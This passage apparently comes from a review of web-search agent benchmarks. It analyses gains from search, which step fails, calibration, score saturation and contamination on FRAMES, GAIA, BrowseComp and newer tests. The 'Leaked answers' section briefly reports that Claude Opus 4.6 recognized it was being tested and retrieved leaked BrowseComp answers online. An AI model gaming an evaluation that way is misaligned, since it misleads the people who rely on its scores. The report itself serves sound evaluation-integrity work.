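FRAMES probably suits ManuSearch because every FRAMES answer depends on Wikipedia, which search engines usually rank highly and ManuSearch prefers when sources conflict. ManuSearch's developers also tuned some settings on FRAMES and GAIA questions, but not on ORION. Still, the comparison between GPT-4o and its search version shows the same order, and as far as is known, nobody tuned that product on Huang and colleagues' samples.

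### A doubtful FRAMES score

The largest gain in the table, 41.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 on FRAMES, is probably wrong. The closed-book score comes from Alzubi and colleagues, who list DeepSeek-R1 at 30.1% on FRAMES and 82.4% on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek R1*, reports almost exactly the reverse, with 82.5% on FRAMES and 30.1% on SimpleQA. Alzubi and colleagues appear to have swapped the two scores.

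Other results also suggest a mistake. A closed-book score of 82.4% on SimpleQA would be more than double GPT-4o's. A score of 30.1% on FRAMES would put DeepSeek-R1 below Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model that scored 34.3%. It would also put DeepSeek-R1 20 points below GPT-4o, although DeepSeek-R1 comfortably beat GPT-4o on both GAIA and ORION when neither could search. *ROMA* repeats the FRAMES figure from Alzubi and colleagues but also lists DeepSeek-R1 at 30.1% on SimpleQA, which matches DeepSeek's own figure.

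Swapping the figures back wouldn't give the right gain. DeepSeek says its FRAMES test measures understanding of long documents, so DeepSeek-R1 probably received the articles. GPT-4o scored 80.5% in the same test, far above the 50.5% that Alzubi and colleagues report for it without web access. DeepSeek-R1's closed-book score on FRAMES is therefore unknown.

If DeepSeek-R1's score from memory were the same as GPT-4o's, the gain from ManuSearch would be 21.3 points, about half the published figure. It would be smaller than the gain on ORION only if DeepSeek-R1 scored more than 65.9% from memory, which is more than GPT-4o Search Preview scored with web access. That seems unlikely, so DeepSeek-R1 probably gained more on FRAMES than on ORION. QwQ's 35.9-point gain is more reliable evidence, because Huang and colleagues measured both of its FRAMES scores themselves.

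### Products that lose to closed-book models

On ORION, DeepSeek-R1 without search scored higher than every commercial search product tested. Models without search also matched or beat several search products on FRAMES and GAIA. On FRAMES, GPT-4o without search scored 50.5%, ahead of Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro (44.4%), Kimi Search (35.9%) and Exa Search Pro (32.8%). On GAIA, DeepSeek-R1 without search scored 31.1%, which beat GPT-4o Search Preview, Kimi and Exa and tied with Perplexity.

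The products also struggled on questions about ordinary Wikipedia subjects, so rare entities are probably not the main reason they did poorly on ORION. Their models, default settings or search methods are more likely causes.

Perplexity's product and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 32 of the 103 GAIA questions correctly (31.1%), and their results at each level differed by at most one question. The tie matters because Perplexity's product reportedly runs on DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity's product searched the web and DeepSeek-R1 did not, but web access added nothing to the total.

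### Equal scores, different demands

The two versions of ManuSearch also did almost equally well on GAIA, with 48 correct answers for QwQ and 49 for DeepSeek-R1. But QwQ answered only 23 correctly from memory, so at least 25 of its 48 correct answers, or 52%, were to questions it had missed without search. For DeepSeek-R1, the minimum was 17 of 49, or 35%, compared with 17 of 130, or 13%, on ORION.

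An agent's score is a poor measure of search if its model could have given most of its correct answers without searching. If two such agents differ by ten points, the better one may just have a more knowledgeable model, and replacing its search engine might hardly change its score.

The gain from search is more informative than the total, but it is a net figure. Suppose c is the closed-book score, r is the share of missed questions that search corrects, and d is the share of correct answers that search spoils. The gain is then

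(1 − c)r − cd

DeepSeek-R1's gain on ORION was 5.9 points, with c = 0.366. Search could, for example, have corrected 9% of the questions the model missed without spoiling any right answers, or corrected 21% and spoiled a fifth of the right answers. In the first case, the agent rarely finds anything useful, while in the second it finds more than twice as much but too often accepts wrong information from a bad page. These problems need different improvements, but we can't tell from the total scores which case applies.

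A small gain can also have causes outside the agent. The search engine may lack the necessary page, or the gold answer may be wrong. Wrong gold answers shrink the gain because the agent can't earn those points from memory or by searching. But even if they made a quarter of ORION's questions unanswerable, DeepSeek-R1's gain on the rest would be only 7.9 points.

A low score and a small gain are therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks search skill in particular. The evidence would be stronger if models scored close to zero on the benchmark from memory and people or well-equipped agents scored highly. LiveBrowseComp, which relies on very recent events, meets the first condition.

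### Limits of the comparison

Huang and colleagues used the GAIA subset from *WebThinker* (2025), an earlier paper on search agents. It has 39 questions at Level 1, 52 at Level 2 and 12 at Level 3. *DAGent* (2026) uses a subset of the same size and describes it as the text-only part of the validation set. That part omits questions that come with images, documents or audio, so it leaves much of what makes GAIA different from an ordinary search benchmark untested.

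The subset also omits many of the hardest questions. It has 12 questions at Level 3, while the full validation set has 26, according to the breakdown in *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026). All three models had the same number of correct answers at this level with and without search: three for QwQ, one for DeepSeek-R1 and none for GPT-4o. But with so few questions, each one changes accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that search doesn't help with hard questions.

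Several closed-book figures come from other studies, which may have used different prompts or judges. GAIA scores may also be contaminated, because the validation answers have been public since 2023 and the models came out later. If a model has memorized those answers, its closed-book score rises and its gain from search shrinks. But some closed-book success is legitimate, since a model can solve GAIA's puzzles by reasoning alone.

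ManuSearch's closed-book fallback works in the other direction, because some answers from memory count towards the score with search. The fallback can only have increased the measured gains or left them unchanged. Its effect on each benchmark is unknown.

### Scores in 2026

Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent that Alibaba released in 2025, scored about 90% on FRAMES, which leaves little room for stronger agents to score higher. *ROMA*, a paper from February 2026, reports lower FRAMES scores for three other systems. The table below compares those scores with the same systems' scores on SEAL-0.

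| System | FRAMES | SEAL-0 |
|---|---|---|
| ROMA with GLM-4.6 | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| Kimi-Researcher | 78.8% | 36.0% |
| GLM-4.6 with ordinary search | 71.2% | 14.5% |

FRAMES still distinguishes ROMA from the same model with ordinary search, as their scores differ by 11 points on its 824 questions. It is less useful for comparing the two strongest systems in the table, which are 3.5 points apart. A gap that small could be due to chance unless results for individual questions show otherwise. The systems are much further apart on SEAL-0, but it has far fewer questions, and they were chosen by strict filtering.

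GAIA scores have risen further. GAIA's official leaderboard lists a top score of 93.4% on the hidden questions, from June 2026. The best result two and a half years earlier was about 15%. The top system scored 97.8% on Level 1, 91.8% on Level 2 and 87.8% on Level 3. These scores match or exceed those of the original human annotators in 2023, although the human scores also cover the public questions.

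The best systems now score too close together for GAIA to rank them. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists several more official entries between 90% and 92.4%, many of them combining models from different companies. A three-point gap is about nine of the hidden questions, so chance could easily explain it. Teams can also submit improved versions, as the makers of JoinAI did with V2.1 and V2.2, which makes small leads even less meaningful.

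Scores on the public validation questions are lower but also tend to cluster. In October 2025, the best agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested with shared software scored 64.8%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From* (2026) reports 75.2% for its own agent, LENI, and estimates 75.4% for Genspark and 73.4% for Manus, two commercial agents. It treats the three scores as statistically indistinguishable. Since the harness alone can change a GAIA score by far more than two points, even a clear difference between agents might not show which one uses the better model.

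The text-only subset has the same problem. *LongSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 12 recent systems on both this subset and BrowseComp. The GAIA scores range from 67.0% to 80.3%, a spread barely wider than the uncertainty from using so few questions, while the BrowseComp scores range from 36.2% to 77.3%. AgentFold and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, are less than five points apart on GAIA but more than 30 apart on BrowseComp.

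The GAIA leaderboard no longer accepts scores on the public questions, which its operators describe as "no longer informative". *Agent Behavior as Code* reports an agent's results on an "augmented" version of GAIA with 378 tasks. The agent scored 59.5%, compared with 76.4% on the original validation set. Its accuracy fell by about 25 points at Level 1 but didn't change at Level 3. Some of the drop could be due to familiarity with the public questions or to the new tasks being harder.

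GAIA's successor, GAIA2, places assistants in simulated applications where messages and events arrive while they work, according to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026). This tests how well an assistant handles a changing situation, so a GAIA2 score can't simply replace a GAIA score as a measure of web search.

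## Which step fails: finding, reading or calculating

Two agents that both score 30% on a benchmark may be failing in different ways. An agent can miss the right pages, misread them, or make mistakes when calculating with the facts it has. If it gets each step right 67% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will answer about 30% of questions correctly (0.67³). The table below compares this hypothetical agent with two others that have the same score.

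| Agent | Finds the pages | Reads them correctly | Calculates correctly | Score | Score if it always found the pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 67% | 67% | 67% | 30% | 45% |
| Weak at searching | 33% | 95% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Weak at calculating | 95% | 95% | 33% | 30% | 31% |

Perfect search would triple the second agent's score but barely raise the third's. A developer who sees only the 30% score can't tell which step each agent needs to improve.

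Errors in finding, reading and calculating are seldom independent. If all three steps fail on the same hard third of the questions, an agent that gets each step right 67% of the time scores 67% overall. Multiplying the three success rates gives the exact score only if each rate covers just the questions on which the earlier steps succeeded. To measure those rates, a benchmark has to record whether each step succeeded as well as the final answer.

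### Scoring the entity and the answer separately

DRBENCHER's questions ask for a number about an unnamed entity, so Lee and colleagues could score the entity and the number separately. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right entity 86% of the time but gave the right number only 20% of the time. On questions about computer security, the six models tested averaged 82% on entities and 1.6% on numbers.

Lee and colleagues then sorted each model's failures by cause. When an answer was wrong but fairly close, they read the model's written reasoning to see whether the model had used a wrong value or miscalculated. The table below gives the results for three models.

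| Cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong property value | 64.0% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Wrong calculation | 15.0% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Wrong entity | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.9% |
| Wrong value or wrong formula, unclear which | 7.0% | 27.7% | 2.7% |

Wrong values were the most common cause of error for five of the six models, while wrong entities were slightly more common for Qwen3-30B. Because the models had no web access, a wrong value here usually means a misremembered fact rather than a misread page.

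Lee and colleagues describe true calculation errors as rare, and they do account for few of the failures. But a model can only make such an error after it has identified the entity and recalled the right values, and that didn't happen often. Claude's counts show this, if the unclear cases are treated as wrong values:

- It identified the entity on 238 of 268 questions (89%).
- It had the right values on 86 of those 238 (36%).
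- It calculated correctly on 54 of those 86 (63%).

These rates multiply to the overall 20%. The first is a little above 86% because it uses the majority result from three runs. Recalling values was clearly the weakest step, but Claude also got more than a third of the calculations wrong even when it had what it needed. If a search tool supplied every value and nothing else changed, Claude would score about 56%. Running the formula as code would probably fix most of the remaining errors.

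None of GPT-5.2's failures were classified as calculation errors, but more than a quarter had an unclear cause, and some of those could be calculation errors.

This method needs questions with an identifiable entity and an answer that code can calculate. It can't test whether an agent can weigh conflicting accounts or explain why something happened.

### Changing only the search tool

BrowseComp-Plus agents search a fixed collection of documents, so Chen and colleagues could change the search tool while keeping the model and the documents the same. Each search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The dense retriever in the table is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

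| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| Search with BM25 | 14.6% | 55.9% |
| Search with the dense retriever | 35.4% | 70.1% |
| All supporting documents supplied | 93.5% | Not reported |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from the better retriever. The share of supporting documents it retrieved rose from 62% to 79%, and it made slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1's score more than doubled.

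In the last row, GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents and answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures with search must come from not finding those documents rather than from misreading them. Annotators checked the other 6.5% and confirmed that the documents contained enough to answer them. These results also suggest that few of the gold answers are wrong, which is hard to establish for ORION. This test is easier than real research, though, because the model had no irrelevant pages to ignore.

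GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it answered 26% of the questions from memory. Chen and colleagues suspect it may have been trained on the original BrowseComp questions.

The short excerpts also caused some failures. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer didn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

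*AgentIR* (2026) reports another large gain from changing the retriever. Its retriever uses the agent's reasoning as well as its search query. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 66.3% with this retriever, 17.6 points more than with the general-purpose retriever that AgentIR's is based on.

These results might suggest that matching words, as BM25 does, is too crude for hard questions. But Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, found that much of BM25's weakness came from its settings. The defaults suit short passages, while documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words. Hsu and colleagues adjusted the settings, let each search retrieve 1,000 documents instead of five, and gave the agent separate tools for browsing results and reading documents. GPT-5's accuracy with BM25 rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% it had scored with the dense retriever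 in the original setup. (They regraded the original answers with their own judge, so these figures differ from Chen and colleagues'.)

BM25 was tuned on 100 of the benchmark's own questions, which may have improved its results a little. The test also compares two particular configurations of the search tools, so the result may not hold for the underlying methods.

Hsu and colleagues also tracked how many of the supporting documents the agent found, saw and used. With GPT-5.5, which scored 83.1%, the searches returned 94.7% of these documents. The agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is shifting from finding evidence to recognizing and using it.

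That depends partly on what counts as returned. A search could return 1,000 documents but initially showed the agent only five, and GPT-5.5 ran about 13 searches per question. A document ranked 800th counts as returned, although hardly anyone would look that far down a list. Better ranking would bring it to the agent's attention, so some of these failures are still search failures.

Other mistakes don't fit neatly under finding, reading or calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 69.8% in the same setup, and Hsu and colleagues found that it often stuck with a poor guess. Their example is a question about a ramen shop near Tokyo Station with a red lantern outside. An agent might first try Ichiran, a well-known chain. If Ichiran doesn't fit, GPT-5.5 tends to go back to the original clues, while Claude tends to keep searching for Ichiran. A better retriever wouldn't fix this, because Claude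 would still be searching for the wrong shop.

BrowseComp-Plus achieves this control by leaving out the changing web, interactive pages and video. It also guarantees that its collection contains the evidence. GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched with Google, ten points lower than with the dense retriever. The annotators may have missed some documents that support an answer, so the retrieval percentages are approximate.

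### Removing hints from the question

Most multi-hop questions help the agent plan its search. Some state every step, such as "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" Others, like those in BrowseComp, leave out the steps but list several attributes of the target, which the agent can use as search terms. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce WebDetective, a benchmark that tests whether agents can work out the steps themselves. For example, the agent is asked only who Kane Cornes's father is.

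That would normally take one search, so the agents use a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each name along a chosen path until the agent visits the page before it. The agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. It then has to infer that Graham is Kane's father, which is likely but not certain, since brothers can have different fathers.

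WebDetective has 200 questions, most of which need two or three such steps. Song and colleagues kept a question only if a strong model failed to answer it from memory, answered it correctly when given the full chain of evidence, and failed again when any one piece was missing. Human reviewers then rejected more than half of about 450 candidates.

The first measure, the knowledge score, is the share of questions for which the agent had all the facts it needed. A fact counts if the agent visited the page that contains it, or if the model can supply it from memory when given a prompt such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". A question also counts if a judge can answer it from the pages the agent visited, which allows for other routes to the answer. A related search score gives extra credit for some correct answers reached by a shorter route.

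The next two measures cover what the agent did with its knowledge. Let S be the number of questions for which it had enough knowledge and I the number for which it didn't. Let A be the number it tried to answer and R the number it refused. If x is the number it answered correctly with enough knowledge, and r is the number it refused without enough, then

knowledge utilization = 2x / (S + A)

good refusal = 2r / (I + R)

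Each is an F1 score, which is high only if the agent acts when it should and only then. Song and colleagues also average the two scores and multiply the average by the knowledge score, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. They tested 25 models, five of which appear below.

| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge score | Knowledge utilization | Good refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
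| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 72.5% | 24.2% | 6.6% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-235B had enough knowledge to answer the question almost as often as Grok-4, but it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. GPT-5 had the highest knowledge score, yet on at least 28% of the questions it had enough knowledge and still didn't give the right answer.

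GPT-5 and Grok-4 have the same accuracy but behaved very differently. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the approximate counts.

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 101 |
| Wrong | 96 | 50 |
| Refused | 3 | 49 |

GPT-5 gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Grok-4. Grok-4 refused 49 questions, although it had enough information to answer about 30 of them. Many users would still prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, but ordinary accuracy scores both the same.

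Song and colleagues conclude that models struggle more to combine evidence than to find it, but the memory test makes this less certain. The prompt about Kane's brother includes the relationship that matters, while an agent answering the original question has to discover it. An agent that never thinks of looking for a brother can still get credit in the knowledge score for knowing about Chad, so a planning failure can be mistaken for a failure to combine evidence.

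Song and colleagues also applied the measures to their own agent, EvidenceLoop, which records its evidence and checks each claim against that record before answering. EvidenceLoop raised the accuracy of its underlying model, DeepSeek-R1, from 20% to 25%, while the knowledge score stayed at 61.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from using facts better, although it amounts to only ten questions.

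WebDetective doesn't use the open web, which makes it much less realistic. For example, people using the real Wikipedia rarely need to find a man's father through his brother's stepmother. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points, so o3-Pro's lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

### Solving a question once in sixteen attempts

Repeated attempts show whether a failure is consistent. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each LoHoSearch question 16 times. Its pass@1 was 9.3%, but it solved 38.3% of the questions at least once.

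If every question had the same 9.3% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have solved about 79% of them at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.907¹⁶). If it had solved the same questions every time, that figure would have been 9.3%. The actual figure is in between, so the model solves many questions occasionally and many others almost never.

If an agent occasionally answers a question correctly, that usually means it can find the necessary pages and carry out every step. Its problem is reliability, and better checking or more attempts may help. If it fails all 16 times, it may lack a necessary skill, the search engine may not list the page, or the gold answer may be wrong. The agent may also be unlucky, since one with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

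Some successes may also be false. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, about 15% of the questions an agent always got wrong would appear solved after 16 attempts. The real effect is probably smaller because agents often repeat the same wrong answer.

A user also could not obtain the 38.3% score, because it requires knowing which of the 16 answers is right. Zhao and colleagues got 24.6% without the gold answer by picking the answer with the highest stated confidence, which worked better than taking a vote. That recovers about half of the gap between 9.3% and 38.3%, but takes roughly 16 times as much computation as a single attempt.

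Voting can fail on hard questions because the right answer may turn up only once or twice. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways of weighting the votes. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 51.6% accuracy per attempt and answered 74.2% of questions correctly in at least one of eight attempts. A simple vote scored 62.0%. Weighting each vote by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words raised this to 65.7%.

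Those probabilities are a poor guide for search agents because a model assigns a high probability to words it is copying from a page, even an irrelevant one. In a typical attempt, 93% of the content words also appeared in the retrieved documents. Kook and colleagues instead weighted each vote by how much of the final answer's text appeared in a single retrieved document, which raised accuracy to 71.1%. This suggests that the agent did not fail on every attempt at many of the questions it originally got wrong, and that a simple check against the retrieved documents could correct those failures.

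### What a stated confidence is worth

Zhao and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into five groups by confidence and calculated

Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in a group, N is the total, accᵢ is the group's accuracy and confᵢ is its average confidence. Suppose an agent gives 80 answers with 90% confidence and gets 20 right, then gives 20 answers with 50% confidence and gets 2 right. The gaps are 65 and 40 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60 points.

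On LoHoSearch, calibration errors ranged from 31 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 76 for LongCat-Flash-Thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 13% of the questions correctly, with an error of 72 points. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 85%. The high errors suggest that the models should have expressed more uncertainty than they did, although Zhao and colleagues interpret them as a sign of "considerable uncertainty". Some models left out the confidence figure, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

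Calibration also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 had a calibration error of about 16 points in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, where it got 83% of questions right, and 48 points on LoHoSearch, where it got 35% right. The setups differed, but the results suggest that its confidence didn't fall nearly enough on the harder questions, where users are most likely to need a warning.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still help to rank answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) measures ranking separately from calibration, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An agent that states 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong ranks its answers perfectly, even if most are wrong. An agent that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are right.

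Search agents seem closer to the first case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a calibration error of 48 points on LoHoSearch, yet choosing its most confident answer more than doubled its accuracy. *BrowseConf* (2025) found a similar pattern on the original BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were right 53% of the time when its stated confidence was 90% to 94%, and almost never right when it was below 70%. A user could safely discard the low-confidence answers but would still have to check the high-confidence ones.

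## How scores on hard search tests have risen

Scores on a hard search test can rise quickly after its release. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is the best-documented case. The strongest system scored about 50% at launch, and several models had passed 90% by September 2026. Agents have become better at searching, but they have also had larger budgets and newer training data, and some have come across the test's answers online.

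### Hard to find, easy to check

For each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the writer started with an answer and worked backwards to a set of clues. One question asks for the name of a learning institution, and its clues include a three-day event the institution held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony it held in 2003. Thousands of institutions could fit either clue, so finding the right one may take hours. Checking a proposed name against the clues is much quicker.

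Zhao and colleagues report that domain experts wrote the BrowseComp questions, checked them in several rounds and filtered them for difficulty. They also report that human testers scored 33.3% at launch. *LiveBrowseComp* later gave BrowseComp questions to its own annotators, who could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%. An agent that scores 30% on BrowseComp therefore does about as well as a patient person using a search engine.

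### From 51.5% to 91.5%

OpenAI Deep Research scored 51.5% at launch, well above the human testers. The table below shows some later scores. The two from November 2025 come from an unsigned leaderboard, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and are less certain than the rest. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

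| Date of report | System | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 54.9% |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.7% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, team of agents | 86.6% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
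| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

Zhao and colleagues describe an even steeper rise, from 30% to over 90% in barely ten months. Their chart starts in August 2025 and follows the main model families, so it leaves out the higher score Deep Research had already reached. Measured from Deep Research's score, the gain is 40 points in 17 months.

BrowseComp can no longer rank the best models. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by about nine questions, which is within the margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points on each score.

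The high scores also indicate that faulty questions did not cause most of the failures on BrowseComp in 2025. When Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, they could confirm the evidence for only 830 of the 1,266 answers. GPT-6 Astra matched about 1,158 of the gold answers, so it must have matched at least 328 of the 436 they left out. Unless leaks or memorized answers account for many of these matches, most of the unconfirmed answers were probably correct.

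### Better models and larger budgets

The clearest evidence that models improved comes from Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher when both models used the same number of tokens on average, so a larger token budget can't explain the gap. However, Opus 4.6 may also have already known more of the answers.

Anthropic also raised the agent's total token limit from one million to ten million, which improved accuracy noticeably. The agent can search for that long because Anthropic's software summarizes its earlier work whenever the context reaches 50,000 tokens. Most questions didn't need the full ten million tokens, so the higher limit mattered mainly on the hardest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gained nothing from it, so a higher limit seems to help only models that can make use of a long search.

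Using teams of agents raised scores less. In Anthropic's team, one agent divides up the work and the others search. The team scored 2.8 points higher than the best single agent, a difference of about 36 questions. The two setups had different token limits, so teamwork may not explain the whole gain.

A strong model can score low when it is allowed too few tool calls. *EvoBrowseComp* allowed each agent 40 tool calls (searches and page visits) and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the results on the English questions.

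| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Questions on which the agent exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| High | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| Maximum | 16.5% | 75.5% |

At maximum effort, the model exceeded the limit on three quarters of the questions, and its score was less than half its score at high effort. The benchmark's main results table uses the maximum setting, so it understates what this model can do.

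### Facts that newer models already know

BrowseComp's facts are fixed, while each new model trains on a more recent copy of the web. As described earlier, some models can answer a large share of the questions from memory. Comparing successive versions of a model on BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp helps estimate how much memory contributes to rising scores. Memory is almost useless for LiveBrowseComp's questions about recent events, so improvement there must come almost entirely from better searching. The table uses scores from the LiveBrowseComp paper.

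| Older → newer model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 51.4% → 61.4% (+10.0) | 37.6% → 38.3% (+0.7) |
| GLM 5.0 → 5.1 | 59.0% → 68.0% (+9.0) | 28.5% → 33.9% (+5.4) |
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 60.6% → 62.4% (+1.8) | 30.5% → 31.7% (+1.2) |

All three newer models gained more on BrowseComp than on LiveBrowseComp, which tests recent facts. GLM's gain on LiveBrowseComp was more than half its gain on BrowseComp, while DeepSeek's score on LiveBrowseComp barely rose. These comparisons are rough because LiveBrowseComp has only 335 questions. DeepSeek V3.2's BrowseComp score is also identical to one that *EvoBrowseComp* took from a published report, so it may come from different software. Still, the pattern suggests that part of the rise in BrowseComp scores reflects what models know.

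*LiveBrowseComp* reports an overall drop of roughly 25 to 40 points between the two benchmarks, although the scores it lists differ by 14 to 36 points. People solved 31% of its questions, almost the same as on BrowseComp, so the recent questions don't seem to be much harder in themselves. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 43.2%, which is better than people did with at least two hours per question, even though memory was almost useless.

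Another experiment in the same paper used BrowseComp-Plus, where researchers can control which documents an agent finds. For this experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses, and argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing useful. But dropping a guess that no page supports is often sensible. On the real web, some page usually supports a correct answer, and a user may prefer an agent that doesn't insist on an unsupported one. The experiment shows that the models often knew the answer beforehand, but it is weaker evidence that they can't search.

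### EvoBrowseComp: questions from 2026

EvoBrowseComp also relies on recent facts, but software agents wrote its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. One agent searches the live web for facts that appeared after January 1, 2026, and combines them into a question. A second discards facts that seem unreliable and older facts that are too well known. A third turns the question into a graph and looks for redundant clues or shortcuts to the answer. The cycle repeats at least five times. Some clues can use older facts, because there aren't enough new ones, but the final answer must be recent.

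Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in both languages, with 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. Without tools, it scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese. The Chinese score is slightly above the paper's stated ceiling of 11% for closed-book scores. Most other models scored below 5% without tools.

In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest version scored 25.0% in English with tools and the largest scored 42.0%. No version exceeded 3% without tools, so the largest model's advantage must have come from searching better or making better use of what it found, rather than from memory. Scores didn't rise steadily with size, since two of the versions in between tied at 29.2%.

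Models scored much lower on EvoBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 69.0% on BrowseComp and 42.0% on EvoBrowseComp. But its BrowseComp score came from another report, and EvoBrowseComp's limit of 40 tool calls may have cut off searches that would have succeeded. EvoBrowseComp's questions may also be harder, since people solved 22% of them within two hours, compared with about 30% for BrowseComp.

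Faulty questions could also account for some of the missing points. Human reviewers checked 400 of the questions against the recorded evidence, and 87.8% passed every check. Only the software looked for rival answers. It had six models answer each question three times and dropped the question if more than 80% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. A question with a rival answer that only a few attempts found would have stayed in the benchmark.

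The paper describes a plan to replace questions once a year, removing any that most leading models can answer without tools. This keeps memorized answers from inflating the scores, but scores from different years won't be directly comparable.

### Leaked answers

Contamination can also happen during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp answers have appeared on the public web in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, so an agent may find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and found its answers.

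Solving questions in unintended ways had a small measured effect on the scores. After improving its checks, Anthropic found 11 questions that the team of agents had solved this way. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the team still got eight right. This lowered the team's score by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic found three more such cases for the best single agent and marked them wrong, which lowered that agent's score by the same amount.

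*EvoBrowseComp* cites Anthropic's findings as confirmation that contamination has compromised BrowseComp. The findings are a good reason to check agents' search records, but leaks of this size can't explain a rise of 40 points. The checks cover only what an agent did during the test, so they can't show whether the model memorized an answer in training. Opus 4.6's public training data ended in May 2025, a month after BrowseComp came out. Later models may have trained on many more pages that discuss BrowseComp's questions.

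Anyone who tests a current agent on ORION, whose answers are also public, will need similar checks.

### LoHoSearch

Zhao and colleagues built LoHoSearch in response to BrowseComp's high scores. GPT-5.5 came first with 34.74%, or 189 of 544 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was second with 15.99%, or 87 questions, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (15.62%) and Kimi K2.6 (15.53%). Service problems and safety refusals affected the DeepSeek and Kimi runs, so GPT-5.5's true lead over them may be smaller. But chance can't explain a gap of about 100 questions, and LoHoSearch clearly separates GPT-5.5 from models that score much closer together on BrowseComp or can't be reliably ranked there.

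The drop from 91.5% on BrowseComp to 34.74% on LoHoSearch looks larger than it is because the scores come from different models, run with different budgets. None of the four models in OpenAI's September table appears in the LoHoSearch results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp with up to ten million tokens per question, but Zhao and colleagues gave it a context of 200,000 tokens for LoHoSearch.

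Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both benchmarks with the same software, so its scores can be compared more fairly. It scored 58.8% on BrowseComp and 10.0% on LoHoSearch, so LoHoSearch is much harder for this model.

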